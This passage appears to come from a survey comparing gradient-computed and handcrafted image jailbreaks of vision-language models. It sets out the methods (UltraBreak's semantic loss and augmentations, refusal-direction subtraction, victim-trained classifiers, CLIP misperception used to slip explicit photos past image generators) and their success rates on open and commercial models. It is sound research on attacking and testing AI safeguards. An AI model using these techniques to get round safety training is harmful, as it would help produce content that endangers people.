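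Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* with a "tokenizer shortcut", a small network that approximates the conversion with a smooth function. They built one version that passes continuous vectors directly to the language part of the model and another that produces a weighted mixture of vocabulary entries.

The tests used 80 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and training used up to 20 others from it. With no attack, Chameleon-7B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the test requests. The best result, 72.5%, came from a single image used for all 80.

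The image needed only a few training requests to reach this level. With the direct shortcut, an image trained on one request succeeded on 31.3% of the test requests, and images trained on ten or twenty each succeeded on 72.5%. With the other shortcut, the rates were 27.5% for one training request, 53.8% for ten and 51.3% for twenty.

The researchers measured their main results with the shortcut still in place, so the model received something slightly different from its normal input. When they removed the shortcut, the success rate of images made for individual requests fell from 70.0% to zero for the direct version and from 71.3% to 47.5% for the other version. The image with the 72.5% success rate used the direct version, so it would probably fail on Chameleon in its normal form.

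An attacker with the weights could run the model with the shortcut, but could also change its internal activity more directly. Rando and colleagues found a direction in Chameleon's internal activity associated with refusal and subtracted it while the model ran. This attack used no image and succeeded on 81.3% of the requests.

Image optimisation still took less computation than GCG in their tests. A successful image needed about 400,000 units and a successful text about 1.06 million, even though the image occupied 1,024 tokens and the text 20.

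The wording of the target answer also made a large difference. For images made for individual requests, an opening that agreed and restated the request succeeded about 70% of the time, while a single word of agreement succeeded less than 20% of the time. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained an image towards one fixed agreeing phrase for all requests, and they report success on up to 93% of SafeBench requests on certain models. A fixed phrase can therefore work, but how well seems to depend on the model and the training method.

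### Breadth has often cost little strength

The toy example suggests that an image made for one request should work better on that request than an image made for many. Three of these papers tested both approaches, and two did not find this advantage. Rando and colleagues found it with one of their two shortcuts but not the other. The table gives success rates in percent. The attack in *Align is not Enough* also includes text.

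| Source and model | Made separately for each request | One attack for many held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, MiniGPT4 | 77.5 | 92 |
| Niu and colleagues, MiniGPT-v2 | 77 | 92 |
| *Align is not Enough*, LLaVA-7B | 80 | 80 |
| *Align is not Enough*, MiniGPT-v2 | 75 | 85 |
| Rando and colleagues, Chameleon-7B with the direct shortcut | 70 | 72.5 |
| Rando and colleagues, Chameleon-7B with the vocabulary-mixture shortcut | 71.3 | 53.8 |

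Rando and colleagues' comparisons are the fairest because both figures in each row concern the same 80 requests. With the direct shortcut, the results for a single image and for separate images differed by only two requests. With the vocabulary-mixture shortcut, the best single image succeeded on 14 fewer requests than the separate images did. One image made for many requests can therefore be less effective than separate images, and on Chameleon the size of the gap depended on how the researchers approximated the gradient. The other papers may have used different requests for the two columns, which could explain some of their larger gaps.

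Niu and colleagues conclude that harmful requests are closely related, so working on them together helps. If refusals of different requests share a cause inside the model, one image could work for many requests by weakening that cause. Rando and colleagues' success in subtracting a single direction is consistent with this explanation.

Overfitting may also contribute. The loss measures only the probability of the wanted opening, while an attack succeeds only if a harmful answer follows. An image computed for one request might produce the exact opening without leading the model to give the harmful answer. Training on many requests favors changes that work more generally. The toy example describes the program's choice correctly when the available images force a trade-off, but in five of the six comparisons the attack made for many requests did at least as well as the attacks made for single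 requests.

### A rerun on Qwen2-VL-7B

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Cui and colleagues reran two of the older attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B, computing and testing them on that model, so the attacks did not have to transfer. They trained the first image on Qi and colleagues' derogatory sentences. They then used it as the starting point for UMK and trained the second stage on 50 SafeBench requests. The table shows each attack's success rate on held-out requests.

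| Collection | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 18.41 | 0.95 | 97.78 |
| AdvBench | 0.38 | 0.38 | 70.00 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26.19 | 5.42 | 54.76 |

On SafeBench, the image trained on harmful text succeeded on three of the 315 held-out requests, while asking directly succeeded on 58. UMK shows that one reusable attack can succeed on almost all unseen requests in a collection, on the model used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues' image also worked on most new requests on the model used to compute it, the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B.

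UMK was less successful on the other two collections, whose requests differ more from its training data. Its score fell on AdvBench, but nearly all of its successes there were due to the attack, because the model answered almost none of those requests without one. On MM-SafetyBench, UMK added only 29 points to the baseline. A judge may not count ordinary answers to that collection's legal, financial and health questions as harmful.

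It is harder to explain why the image trained on harmful text failed. Poor pixel optimisation in general is unlikely to be the cause, since further training turned the same starting image into part of an attack that worked on 98% of SafeBench requests. The second stage added both text and request-answer pairs, so the rerun does not show how much each contributed.

The most likely cause is that the original objective contains no requests. The image is optimized to make the model write certain kinds of sentences when the user has typed nothing. When a user types a request, the image may still lead the model to write such sentences instead of doing the task. Cui and colleagues' judge counted an answer as a success only if it fulfilled the request, so unrelated abuse would be a failure. Wang, Ji and colleagues had already seen this kind of failure on MiniGPT4, though much less often.

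This explanation also fits the fact that the image did worse than no attack. If the image had no effect, the success rate should have stayed near the baseline. On MM-SafetyBench, the image lowered the success rate by 21 points on Qwen2-VL-7B but by only five to ten points on five other models. It therefore seems to have affected its own model strongly, but not in a way that helped the attacker. *VisInject: Disruption != Injection* (2026), an evaluation of universal image attacks, makes the same distinction in its title between disrupting a model's output and inserting the content an attacker wants.

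Differences in safety training may explain why the method had worked before. MiniGPT4 answered 37% of AdvBench requests with no attack, while Qwen2-VL-7B answered 0.38%. Different judges scored the two models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that MiniGPT4 was already much more likely to comply. An image that makes harmful language more likely in general might be enough for such a model, while a model that refuses more firmly may need an image trained specifically to make it answer requests.

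Cui and colleagues' success rates do not separate refusals from unrelated or garbled answers, so the rates cannot confirm this account. The rerun also used the older method as a baseline for a new attack, and a different set of harmful sentences or more careful tuning might have produced a better image.

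## Does a computed image work on models it was not made for?

A computed image usually fails on models it was not made for. Newer methods have produced single images that work for many requests on several open models, but on the most advanced closed models, the results are weak or come from images made for one request each. Small changes that only alter what a model identifies in a picture transfer to other models much better.

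### Over 40 open models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a public collection whose models differ in known ways, such as their vision encoder, language model or training data. The researchers computed each image using the loss summed over many pairs of requests and answers, and also over the models when they attacked several at once.

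They first computed images on 30 of the models, one model at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was computed on within 500 steps, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

Earlier research on image classifiers and text jailbreaks had often improved transfer by attacking several models together. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore computed one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on held-out requests, and failed on every model outside the group.

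Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which suggests a possible reason the images transferred poorly. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that, because images can vary in many more ways than text, a huge number of them may satisfy the objective on any given model. Many of these images may exploit features that only that model has, and requiring an image to work on seven more models may rule out too few of them. The researchers stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

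Earlier papers had reported more success across models. Qi and colleagues found that their image made other models' output more toxic, and Niu and colleagues claimed that their images jailbroke other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that Qi and colleagues' result falls short of a full jailbreak, and that Niu and colleagues' tests differed from their own.

### Near-identical models are an exception

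Schaeffer and colleagues then tested for transfer between nearly identical models. They had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the answers were, so the percentages in these experiments are not attack success rates.

Four of the models started from the same vision encoder, language model and random values in the connector. Their developers then trained them on overlapping data. An image computed on the first model raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

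Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. The researchers computed an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

Transfer was much stronger when the attacker had many models very similar to the victim. The researchers took nine models that differed in small details of training, set one aside as the victim and computed an image on the other eight. The score came close to the maximum on every victim except one, to which no image transferred, not even one computed on all eight of the others. That model's developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-VL. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the connector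 passes image features to the language model.

An attacker who targets a closed model rarely has eight near-copies of it. Products based on a lightly fine-tuned public model may be more vulnerable, because the attacker could use the public model as a near-copy.

### Why pictures may transfer worse than text

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues try to explain these failures in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), along with a similar result from Rando and colleagues, who saw no transfer between Chameleon models. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation of the input. Two models can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently, so a changed input should affect both, but a changed representation may affect only one.

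They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model turns an input into a vector h and outputs the number w · h. A second model gives exactly the same outputs, but it stores h in a rotated form and rotates w to compensate. Any change to the input affects both models equally. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the outputs change by different amounts:

First model: w · δ

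Second model: w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation

If Q is random, the change in the second model is as likely to work against the attacker as for them. It also tends to be smaller the more numbers each vector has. With 4,096 numbers in each vector, an attack designed to have the largest effect on the first model has on average about 1.2% of that effect on the second, either for or against the attacker. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the proof illustrates the idea but can't predict transfer between VLMs.

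They argue that a computed picture resembles the second kind of attack. The language model learned from text, and the connector inserts the picture as a set of vectors, much as if someone had changed the model's internal state directly.

Two experiments support this. In the first, the researchers computed a text string on pairs of Prismatic models and tried it on 14 others. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, whereas computed images had barely transferred within the same collection. In the second, they compared how different VLMs represent 100 ordinary pictures and found that no two models had similar representations just after the connector. When the researchers left out the connector and directly optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attack transferred. This result identifies the obstacle, but attackers can't use the method because they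 can't upload such vectors as a picture.

The argument cannot apply to every picture, because FigStep's images also pass through a connector and still work on many models. Developers train each connector to pass on what a picture shows, so recognisable content probably reaches most language models in a usable form. A pattern that depicts nothing has no agreed meaning, so each connector may treat it differently.

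### Rewarding meaning instead of exact words

Cui and colleagues designed their attack, UltraBreak, to depend less on the peculiarities of a single model. It needs only one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B in the main tests, and changes the usual method in two ways.

The first change is to the target answer. The usual loss rewards only one exact sequence of words, so an answer that agrees in different words counts as a failure. The program keeps adjusting the pixels until the surrogate produces that exact sequence, and the last adjustments are likely to exploit details of the surrogate that other models don't share.

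UltraBreak rewards similar meaning instead. Language models represent each word as a vector, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. At each position in the answer, the program averages the vectors of all possible next words, weighted by their probability. The loss falls as the direction of this average gets closer to that of a blend of the vectors for the wanted word and the words that follow it. Many wordings can then score well, so the image only has to push the model towards the right kind of answer.

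The blend can be too narrow or too broad. When it contained only the current word, the loss changed almost as abruptly from one image to the next as the usual loss does. When it was too broad, the program could lower the loss with words that were easy to produce but useless. In one test, the most likely first token was a comma.

The second change is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at each step before giving it to the surrogate, and to penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Patterns that need every pixel in an exact place stop working under these conditions, but larger, smoother shapes can still work. The resulting shapes looked somewhat like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that they affect many VLMs in similar ways because developers commonly train VLMs to read text.

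UltraBreak also adds fixed wording to every typed request, asking for a list of steps and telling the model how to begin. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on five open models other than the surrogate.

| Collection | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 40.6 | 41.5 | 20.0 | 71.1 |
| AdvBench | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 52.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.1 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 58.5 |

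The two older attacks did about as well as asking directly, or worse, while UltraBreak did 23 to 46 percentage points better than asking directly. The tradeoff was a weaker attack on the surrogate, where UltraBreak scored 81.6% on SafeBench compared with UMK's 97.8%.

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. The next table shows percent success rates on SafeBench for the surrogate and four of the other models.

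| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Average of four other models |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.4 | 40.9 |
| Added wording, no image | 15.9 | 40.8 |
| Image without the shifts and smoothing | 89.8 | 52.0 |
| Image trained towards exact words | 72.4 | 55.8 |
| Full UltraBreak | 81.6 | 71.8 |

Without the image, the attack's wording added nothing on average. The four models answered 40.8% of the requests with the wording alone and 40.9% with no attack. The wording raised the rate on two models and lowered it on the other two, including GLM-4.1V, where it fell from 46.0% to 7.6%. Adding the image to the wording raised the average by 31 points.

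LLaVA-1.6 does distort the averages. On AdvBench, the wording alone succeeded on 91.2% of requests to this model and the full attack on 92.9%, so the image added almost nothing. On the other three models, adding the image raised average success on AdvBench from 4.3% to 45.9%. This is good evidence that one image can work for many requests on models that were not used to make it.

The table also supports the reasoning behind the design. Without the shifts and smoothing, the image did better on the surrogate but much worse on other models, as expected from overfitting. With these restrictions but the usual loss, it did worse on both. Cui and colleagues explain that the restrictions make a good image harder to find, and that rewarding meaning makes the search easier again.

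### Small and large commercial models

Cui and colleagues also tested UltraBreak on commercial models, again with an image computed on Qwen2-VL-7B. For the three smaller models, they left out the most harmful requests, partly to keep the providers from blocking them. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
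| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

On the three small models, the average rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. UMK did almost as well on GPT-4.1-nano, with 37.8%, but on the other two models it did worse than no attack.

UltraBreak had no clear effect on GPT-5. The percentages suggest a test of about 50 requests, so the two-point gain is probably a single request. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded less often than asking directly. The image or the added wording may have made the requests look more suspicious, but the researchers did not test the wording separately on these models.

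Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results to the size of frontier models, which are at least ten times as large as the surrogate. They had computed images on Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion. The images generally transferred better when the surrogate was larger and worse when the target was larger. They expect a larger surrogate would allow attacks on larger models, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

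This is thin evidence for such a broad explanation, because it comes from two surrogates and three victims made by the same company. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the small models in their safety training and possibly in the filters around them. Either difference could make an attack fail even if the surrogate were as large as the model it targets.

### Searching for images that tolerate change

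An image that stops working after a slight change to the model it was computed on is unlikely to work on a different model. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary computed images are this fragile. Images computed on LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped working after either a small change to their pixels or a change of 0.0002 to the model's weights.

They traced the fragility to two causes. One lies in the model's early layers. The researchers gradually mixed an attack image's internal features with those of an ordinary photograph. In layer 31, the attack still worked when 40% of the mixture came from the photograph, but in layer 11 it worked only when more than 90% came from the attack image. The other cause is fine detail. Partway through optimisation, the attack relied mostly on broad shapes and gradual colour changes, which carry much of a picture's meaning. Later it relied increasingly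 on fine texture, which could quickly reduce the loss further.

FORCE, presented at CVPR in 2026, corrects for both. It searches for images whose close neighbours also succeed, especially neighbours that produce different features in the early layers. It also reduces fine detail whose influence has grown too large. Its aim resembles UltraBreak's, but its loss covers only one request at a time, so the results show transferability but not universality.

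The table compares FORCE with a standard gradient attack on 100 harmful requests. For each request, Lin and colleagues tried up to 100 images on the victim model and counted a success if any worked.

| Victim model | Standard attack (%) | FORCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 84 | 92 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61 | 69 |
| Idefics3 | 53 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 |
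| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |

The high rates on the first three models do not prove strong transfer, because the comparison lacks a no-attack baseline and allows 100 attempts. On AdvBench, FORCE succeeded on 43.8% of requests on LLaVA-1.6, but Cui and colleagues found that this model answered 21.4% of them without any attack. A model that often complies without an attack may well comply at least once in 100 tries.

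Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on the three commercial models, but that is a relative gain over very low rates. Across three collections of requests, FORCE succeeded on 1% to 3% with GPT-5, 1% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% to 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers allowed only one image for each of the 100 requests in the table, the rates were 2%, 0% and 3%.

They also tested GCG on the five open models, where text did not consistently transfer better. The text attack beat FORCE on Llama 3.2 Vision, by 13% to 2%, and on LLaVA-1.6, by 74% to 69%, but FORCE did better on the other three. The researchers had computed the text on a Mistral language model, which may have helped it on LLaVA-1.6, because the version they attacked is also built on Mistral.

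### One image on two recent open models

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack called Jailbreak Connectivity in September and October 2026. It also looks for a region of successful images instead of a single point, but does so by joining two images that already work. Simply blending the two often fails. On Qwen3-VL-8B, only 12 of 21 evenly spaced blends jailbroke the model. The program therefore bends the straight line between the images into a curve and adjusts the curve until the images along it succeed. In the same test, all 21 images on the curve worked.

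The attacker can then search along the curve for images that also work on another model. To guide this search, the researchers train two small classifiers for each additional victim, using its responses to earlier attack images. One predicts whether the victim will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether an answer will be harmful. This requires only black-box access, but the attacker must first send images to the victim and collect its answers. UltraBreak does not require this step.

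When the attack made one image per request with Qwen3-VL-8B as its base, it succeeded on 70.0% of requests to InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% of requests to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time on both. Without the classifier that predicts refusals, the rate on InternVL3.5-8B fell to 39.3%, and without the curve it fell to 27.7%.

FORCE did nearly as well in the same comparison, with 66.1% and 74.6%, although it uses no classifiers trained on the victims. These rates are far above the 2% and 11% that Lin and colleagues found on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang and colleagues computed the images on a much newer model and used different requests, victims and judges, so it is unclear why the rates were higher.

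For the universal version, the researchers trained an image to make the base model produce 100 harmful sentences from AdvBench, with no typed request during training. Averaged over five runs, this image worked on 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 on InternVL3.5-8B. Qi and colleagues' method worked on 17 of the requests on Qwen3-VL-8B.

InternVL3.5-8B rarely answered plain requests in the other tests, so the attack probably caused most of the 22 successes. But with only 40 requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The universal objective can also include the classifiers for a second model. If it did here, InternVL3.5-8B's own responses helped to shape the image.

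Zhang and colleagues left requests out of the training and still succeeded on most new requests to Qwen3-VL-8B. This complicates the explanation for why Qi and colleagues' method failed on Qwen2-VL-7B. That failure suggested that an image must be trained on requests to make a stricter model answer them. The choice of harmful sentences may matter more than whether the training includes requests, or the newer model may respond differently to such images.

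The same researchers also attacked two closed models, with average success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made a separate image for each request and used classifiers trained on the victims' behaviour. Success on GPT-5.6 ranged from 18.9% for political lobbying to 60.7% for privacy violations. They used the newer GPT-6 as the judge and did not attack it. Computed images can therefore contribute to attacks on recent closed models, but the universal test covered only the two open ones.

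### Changing what a model sees transfers better

Computed images transfer much more reliably when the attacker only wants a model to misread a picture. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on closed models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, using a technique from 2016. They slightly altered a photograph until several open CLIP models represented it much like a chosen target, which could be another picture or a short text.

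In one test, they altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events to resemble the words "fake news" and asked six VLMs whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and a Gemini 3 model in all of them. In another test, they altered portraits of ten public figures to resemble one another. Hiding what a picture showed was easier than replacing it with something specific. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%.

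Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, improved the method by concentrating the alterations on the parts of each picture that mattered most. They found these parts by covering different areas and recording how an open VLM's description changed. They computed the alterations on eight open vision encoders, without querying the victim models in advance. The attack succeeded on 93% of 100 picture pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two earlier attacks had done about equally well on the first two models but reached only 9% and 20% on Claude.

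These rates count an attack as successful even if the victim model's description of the altered picture is only moderately similar to its description of the target. On GPT-5, the description matched at least one of three target keywords in 88% of cases but all three in only 19%. The attacks changed what the models reported seeing but often didn't reproduce the target in detail.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attribute the better transfer to low-level visual representations that many models share. Different vision encoders learn to recognise the same objects and people, so if several open encoders recognise an image as a doll, a closed model probably will too. The attacker doesn't need to know how the connector works or what makes the language model refuse. A jailbreak, however, has to change whether the model refuses, and no ordinary picture means "answer every request".

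This also suggests that size alone does not explain UltraBreak's weak results on GPT-5, since CLIP models are far smaller than the closed models they helped to fool. A large surrogate might still matter for jailbreaks, which have to influence the language model as well as the vision encoder.

An attacker can sometimes get around a safety rule by making the model misread a picture. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered ten explicit photographs so that models would mistake them for dolls or teddy bears. Three image generators had refused to redraw any of the originals as cartoons, but they accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests for the altered versions. The method works because the prohibited material is in the picture. If the attacker types a harmful request, the model can still read it, whatever it sees in the image.

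An attacker could instead alter an innocent-looking image until a model recognizes a harmful subject in it, as *Jailbreak in Pieces* does, and then ask an innocent-sounding question about the image. This kind of change transfers well, but each image represents only one subject, so a request about something else needs a new image.

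## Which approach succeeds more often when both are tested on the same requests?

Neither approach consistently succeeds more often. On an open model from 2023, FigStep succeeded far more often than an early image computed for reuse. In a 2026 comparison on newer open models, a single UltraBreak image succeeded about as often as FigStep, which makes a separate image for each request. On two recent commercial models, computed images succeeded more than twice as often as FigStep, but the researchers computed a new image for each request. None of these studies tested a single reusable image and a handcrafted attack on the same leading commercial model.

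### FigStep against earlier image attacks

Gong and colleagues compared FigStep with other attacks on the version of MiniGPT4 built on Llama 2. They used 150 SafeBench questions, 50 each on illegal activities, hate speech and malware. The model had answered none of them when asked directly, so every success was due to an attack. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack | Type | Illegal activities | Hate speech | Malware |
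|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | handcrafted | 82 | 38 | 86 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | handcrafted | 38 | 22 | 38 |
| Visual-RolePlay | handcrafted | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Qi and colleagues' image | gradient-based | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| *Jailbreak in Pieces* | gradient-based | 32 | 20 | 30 |
| FigStep picture disguised as noise | gradient-based | 80 | 38 | 80 |

FigStep, a handcrafted attack, had an average success rate of 69% across the three topics, compared with 15% for Qi and colleagues' gradient-based image. But the choice of attack mattered as much as whether it was handcrafted or gradient-based. Visual-RolePlay, a handcrafted attack that asks the model to play a villain shown in a picture, did worse than every gradient-based image on every topic.

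Gong and colleagues say Qi and colleagues' image scored low because it was trained on a general collection of harmful sentences instead of the question the attacker wants answered. The same method did much better in Qi and colleagues' own tests, but the model they used already complied with 20% to 50% of their requests.

The disguised version of FigStep supports this explanation. The researchers started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model's vision encoder represented the image much as it represented the FigStep picture. The computed image carried the content of the request, and its success rate was within six points of the original's on every topic. But it lacks the main advantage of each approach, because the attacker needs access to the vision encoder and a new image for each request.

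This result is old and comes from one model, and the people who ran the test had designed FigStep, the winning attack. They counted a question as a success for FigStep if any of five attempts worked. They also gave five attempts to each of the four text-only attacks they tested, but they don't mention doing so for the computed images. On a different sample of questions, FigStep succeeded against this model on about 60% with one attempt and 90% with five, so extra attempts might explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

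### One UltraBreak image against a new FigStep image each time

Cui and colleagues compared a single UltraBreak image with the separate images that FigStep's designers had published for each of 315 SafeBench requests. The table shows success rates, in percent, on five models that were not used to compute the UltraBreak image.

| Model | No attack | FigStep | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.86 | 69.52 | 72.70 |
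| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.29 | 53.97 | 60.32 |
| Kimi-VL | 39.37 | 73.02 | 67.94 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.03 | 88.25 | 66.03 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.32 | 47.94 | 88.25 |
| **Average of all five** | 40.57 | 66.54 | 71.05 |
| **Average without LLaVA-1.6** | 30.64 | 71.19 | 66.75 |

UltraBreak has the higher average across all five models, but the lower average when LLaVA-1.6 is excluded. Cui and colleagues do not report the bottom row, which is calculated here from the rates above it.

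The averages are worth comparing without LLaVA-1.6 because that model answers 80% of the requests with no attack. Testing an attack on it therefore mostly measures whether the attack makes the model less likely to answer. FigStep's success rate was 32 points lower than asking directly. UltraBreak's was eight points higher, but the gain did not come from its image. The fixed wording that UltraBreak adds to each request succeeded on 92.1% of requests without the image and 88.3% with it.

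FigStep's lead on the other four models also depends on one model. Each attack won on two of the four, and FigStep has the higher average because it led by 22 points on GLM-4.1V. Leaving out GLM-4.1V as well puts UltraBreak ahead again, by 67.0% to 65.5%. UltraBreak's added wording seems to have hurt it on GLM-4.1V, where the wording alone succeeded much less often than a plain request. In a separate test on that model, changing one fixed phrase in the wording raised UltraBreak's success rate from 66.0% to 72.1%. A difference of four or five points between the averages is therefore too small to show which attack is stronger.

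Tying with FigStep is still a good result for UltraBreak, because it used one image and FigStep used 315. The older gradient-based attacks succeeded far less often on the same five models.

The methods' success rates are close only on models other than the one used to compute the images. On that model, Qwen2-VL-7B, FigStep succeeded on 44.8% of requests, compared with 81.6% for UltraBreak and 97.8% for UMK. An attacker who has the victim model's weights therefore has a clear reason to prefer a computed image, at least on this model.

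Both attacks also have ties to SafeBench, since FigStep's designers created the collection and Cui and colleagues trained the UltraBreak image on 50 other questions from it. UltraBreak's average success rate on the four models other than LLaVA-1.6 fell from 66.8% on SafeBench to 42.0% on AdvBench, whose requests differ more from the training questions. FigStep's rate might have fallen too, but Cui and colleagues tested it only on SafeBench because it has no universal image. They could still have made a FigStep image for each AdvBench request, as Weng and colleagues had already done for 200 requests from another collection.

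### Images computed separately for each request

Zhang and colleagues found the largest recent advantage for computed images when they compared their attack, Jailbreak Connectivity, with FigStep in September and October 2026. Jailbreak Connectivity succeeded on 41.94% of requests on GPT-5.6, compared with 17.25% for FigStep, and on 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 19.71%. It also succeeded more often than FigStep in all 13 request categories on both models.

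Both attacks used a new image for each request, so the comparison doesn't show that one computed image can beat many handcrafted ones. Zhang and colleagues tested their universal image on only two open models and didn't compare it with FigStep.

Zhang and colleagues also used the victim's earlier responses to guide their search, while FigStep prints the request once and uses no feedback from the victim. They say they gave all methods the same optimisation budget, but this makes little difference to FigStep, which doesn't optimise anything. The result is good evidence that fitting an image to both the request and the victim works better than printing the request in a standard layout.

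Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two commercial models answered the plain requests. Both attacks used the same requests, so the gap between their success rates doesn't depend on this baseline. But without it, we can't tell how much of either success rate the attack caused, or whether FigStep did better than simply asking. On three open models, plain requests succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time, but the commercial models could differ.

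The researchers ran another comparison of the two families on those open models. They had full access to each model and computed images directly on it. For Qi and colleagues' method, they used harmful sentences specific to each category, so one image presumably served a whole category. They compared this method with MM-SafetyBench's handcrafted images, which differ for each request. The table shows average success rates in percent.

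| Attack | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.86 | 5.04 | 5.18 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 22.97 | 26.17 | 24.93 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 24.55 | 27.83 | 29.59 |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | 84.01 | 85.77 | 97.95 |

The handcrafted images did slightly better than Qi and colleagues' method on all three models, even though that method had white-box access. Jailbreak Connectivity, again with images computed for individual requests, did far better than either. But on malware requests to InternVL3.5-8B, it succeeded 9.6% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the handcrafted images.

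### Results from two larger benchmarks

MMJ-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Weng and colleagues, tested both families on the same 200 requests and six open models. GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, scored the answers. The table shows average success rates in percent. For Qi and colleagues' method, it shows the version with the highest average.

| Input | GPT-4 as judge | HarmBench classifier as judge |
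|---|---|---|
| Typed request | 29.2 | 22.6 |
| Typed request with a blank image | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| FigStep | 51.7 | 25.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 39.1 | 22.2 |
| HADES | 54.1 | 26.4 |
| Qi and colleagues' image | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| Niu and colleagues' image | 46.1 | 42.1 |

Which approach succeeds more often depends on the judge. HADES and FigStep did better than every computed image when GPT-4 was the judge, but every computed image did better than every handcrafted attack when the HarmBench classifier was used instead. HADES includes a computed layer, but the result reverses just as clearly for FigStep, which has none.

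The judges checked different things. Weng and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the model's answer and asked whether it contained anything unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer carries out the request. They suggest that a model shown a harmful picture often describes it without carrying out the request, which GPT-4 may count as a success and the classifier may not. The classifier's standard is closer to what an attacker wants.

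Even by that standard, the computed images did little better than a blank one. A blank image attached to the typed request succeeded 39.9% of the time, about as often as Qi and colleagues' image and only two percentage points less often than Niu and colleagues'. Most of the computed images' advantage over typed text seems to come from attaching any picture. Weng and colleagues had computed Qi and colleagues' images on different models from the ones they attacked, so this result fits the other evidence that such images transfer poorly.

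The averages also hide large differences between models. On Qwen-VL, FigStep succeeded on 85.5% of requests according to GPT-4 and 42.0% according to the classifier, while no computed image succeeded on more than 13% according to either. On the two MiniGPT4 models, FigStep did worse than both typed requests and every computed image. Weng and colleagues found that MiniGPT4 often mistook FigStep's message for a request to create a picture, and that InstructBLIP, another open model, just repeated the printed text.

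With a computed image, the attacker still types the request in full, so a model that often complies without an attack will probably keep complying. FigStep moves the request into the picture, so it fails if the model can't read the picture or follow the task. This may be why FigStep did worse than no attack on LLaVA-1.6. Comparisons on weakly trained models therefore tend to favour computed images, unless the researchers subtract the requests that would have succeeded without an attack.

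A larger benchmark from 2025 can't show which approach succeeds more often, because it tested the two kinds of attack on different models. Jia and colleagues tested 13 attacks and count 18 models in total. They ran the five gradient-based attacks only on MiniGPT4, where success ranged from 15.4% to 62.9%, and the eight black-box attacks, including FigStep, on 16 other models. Comparing the two groups' scores would largely mean comparing an early open model with much newer ones.

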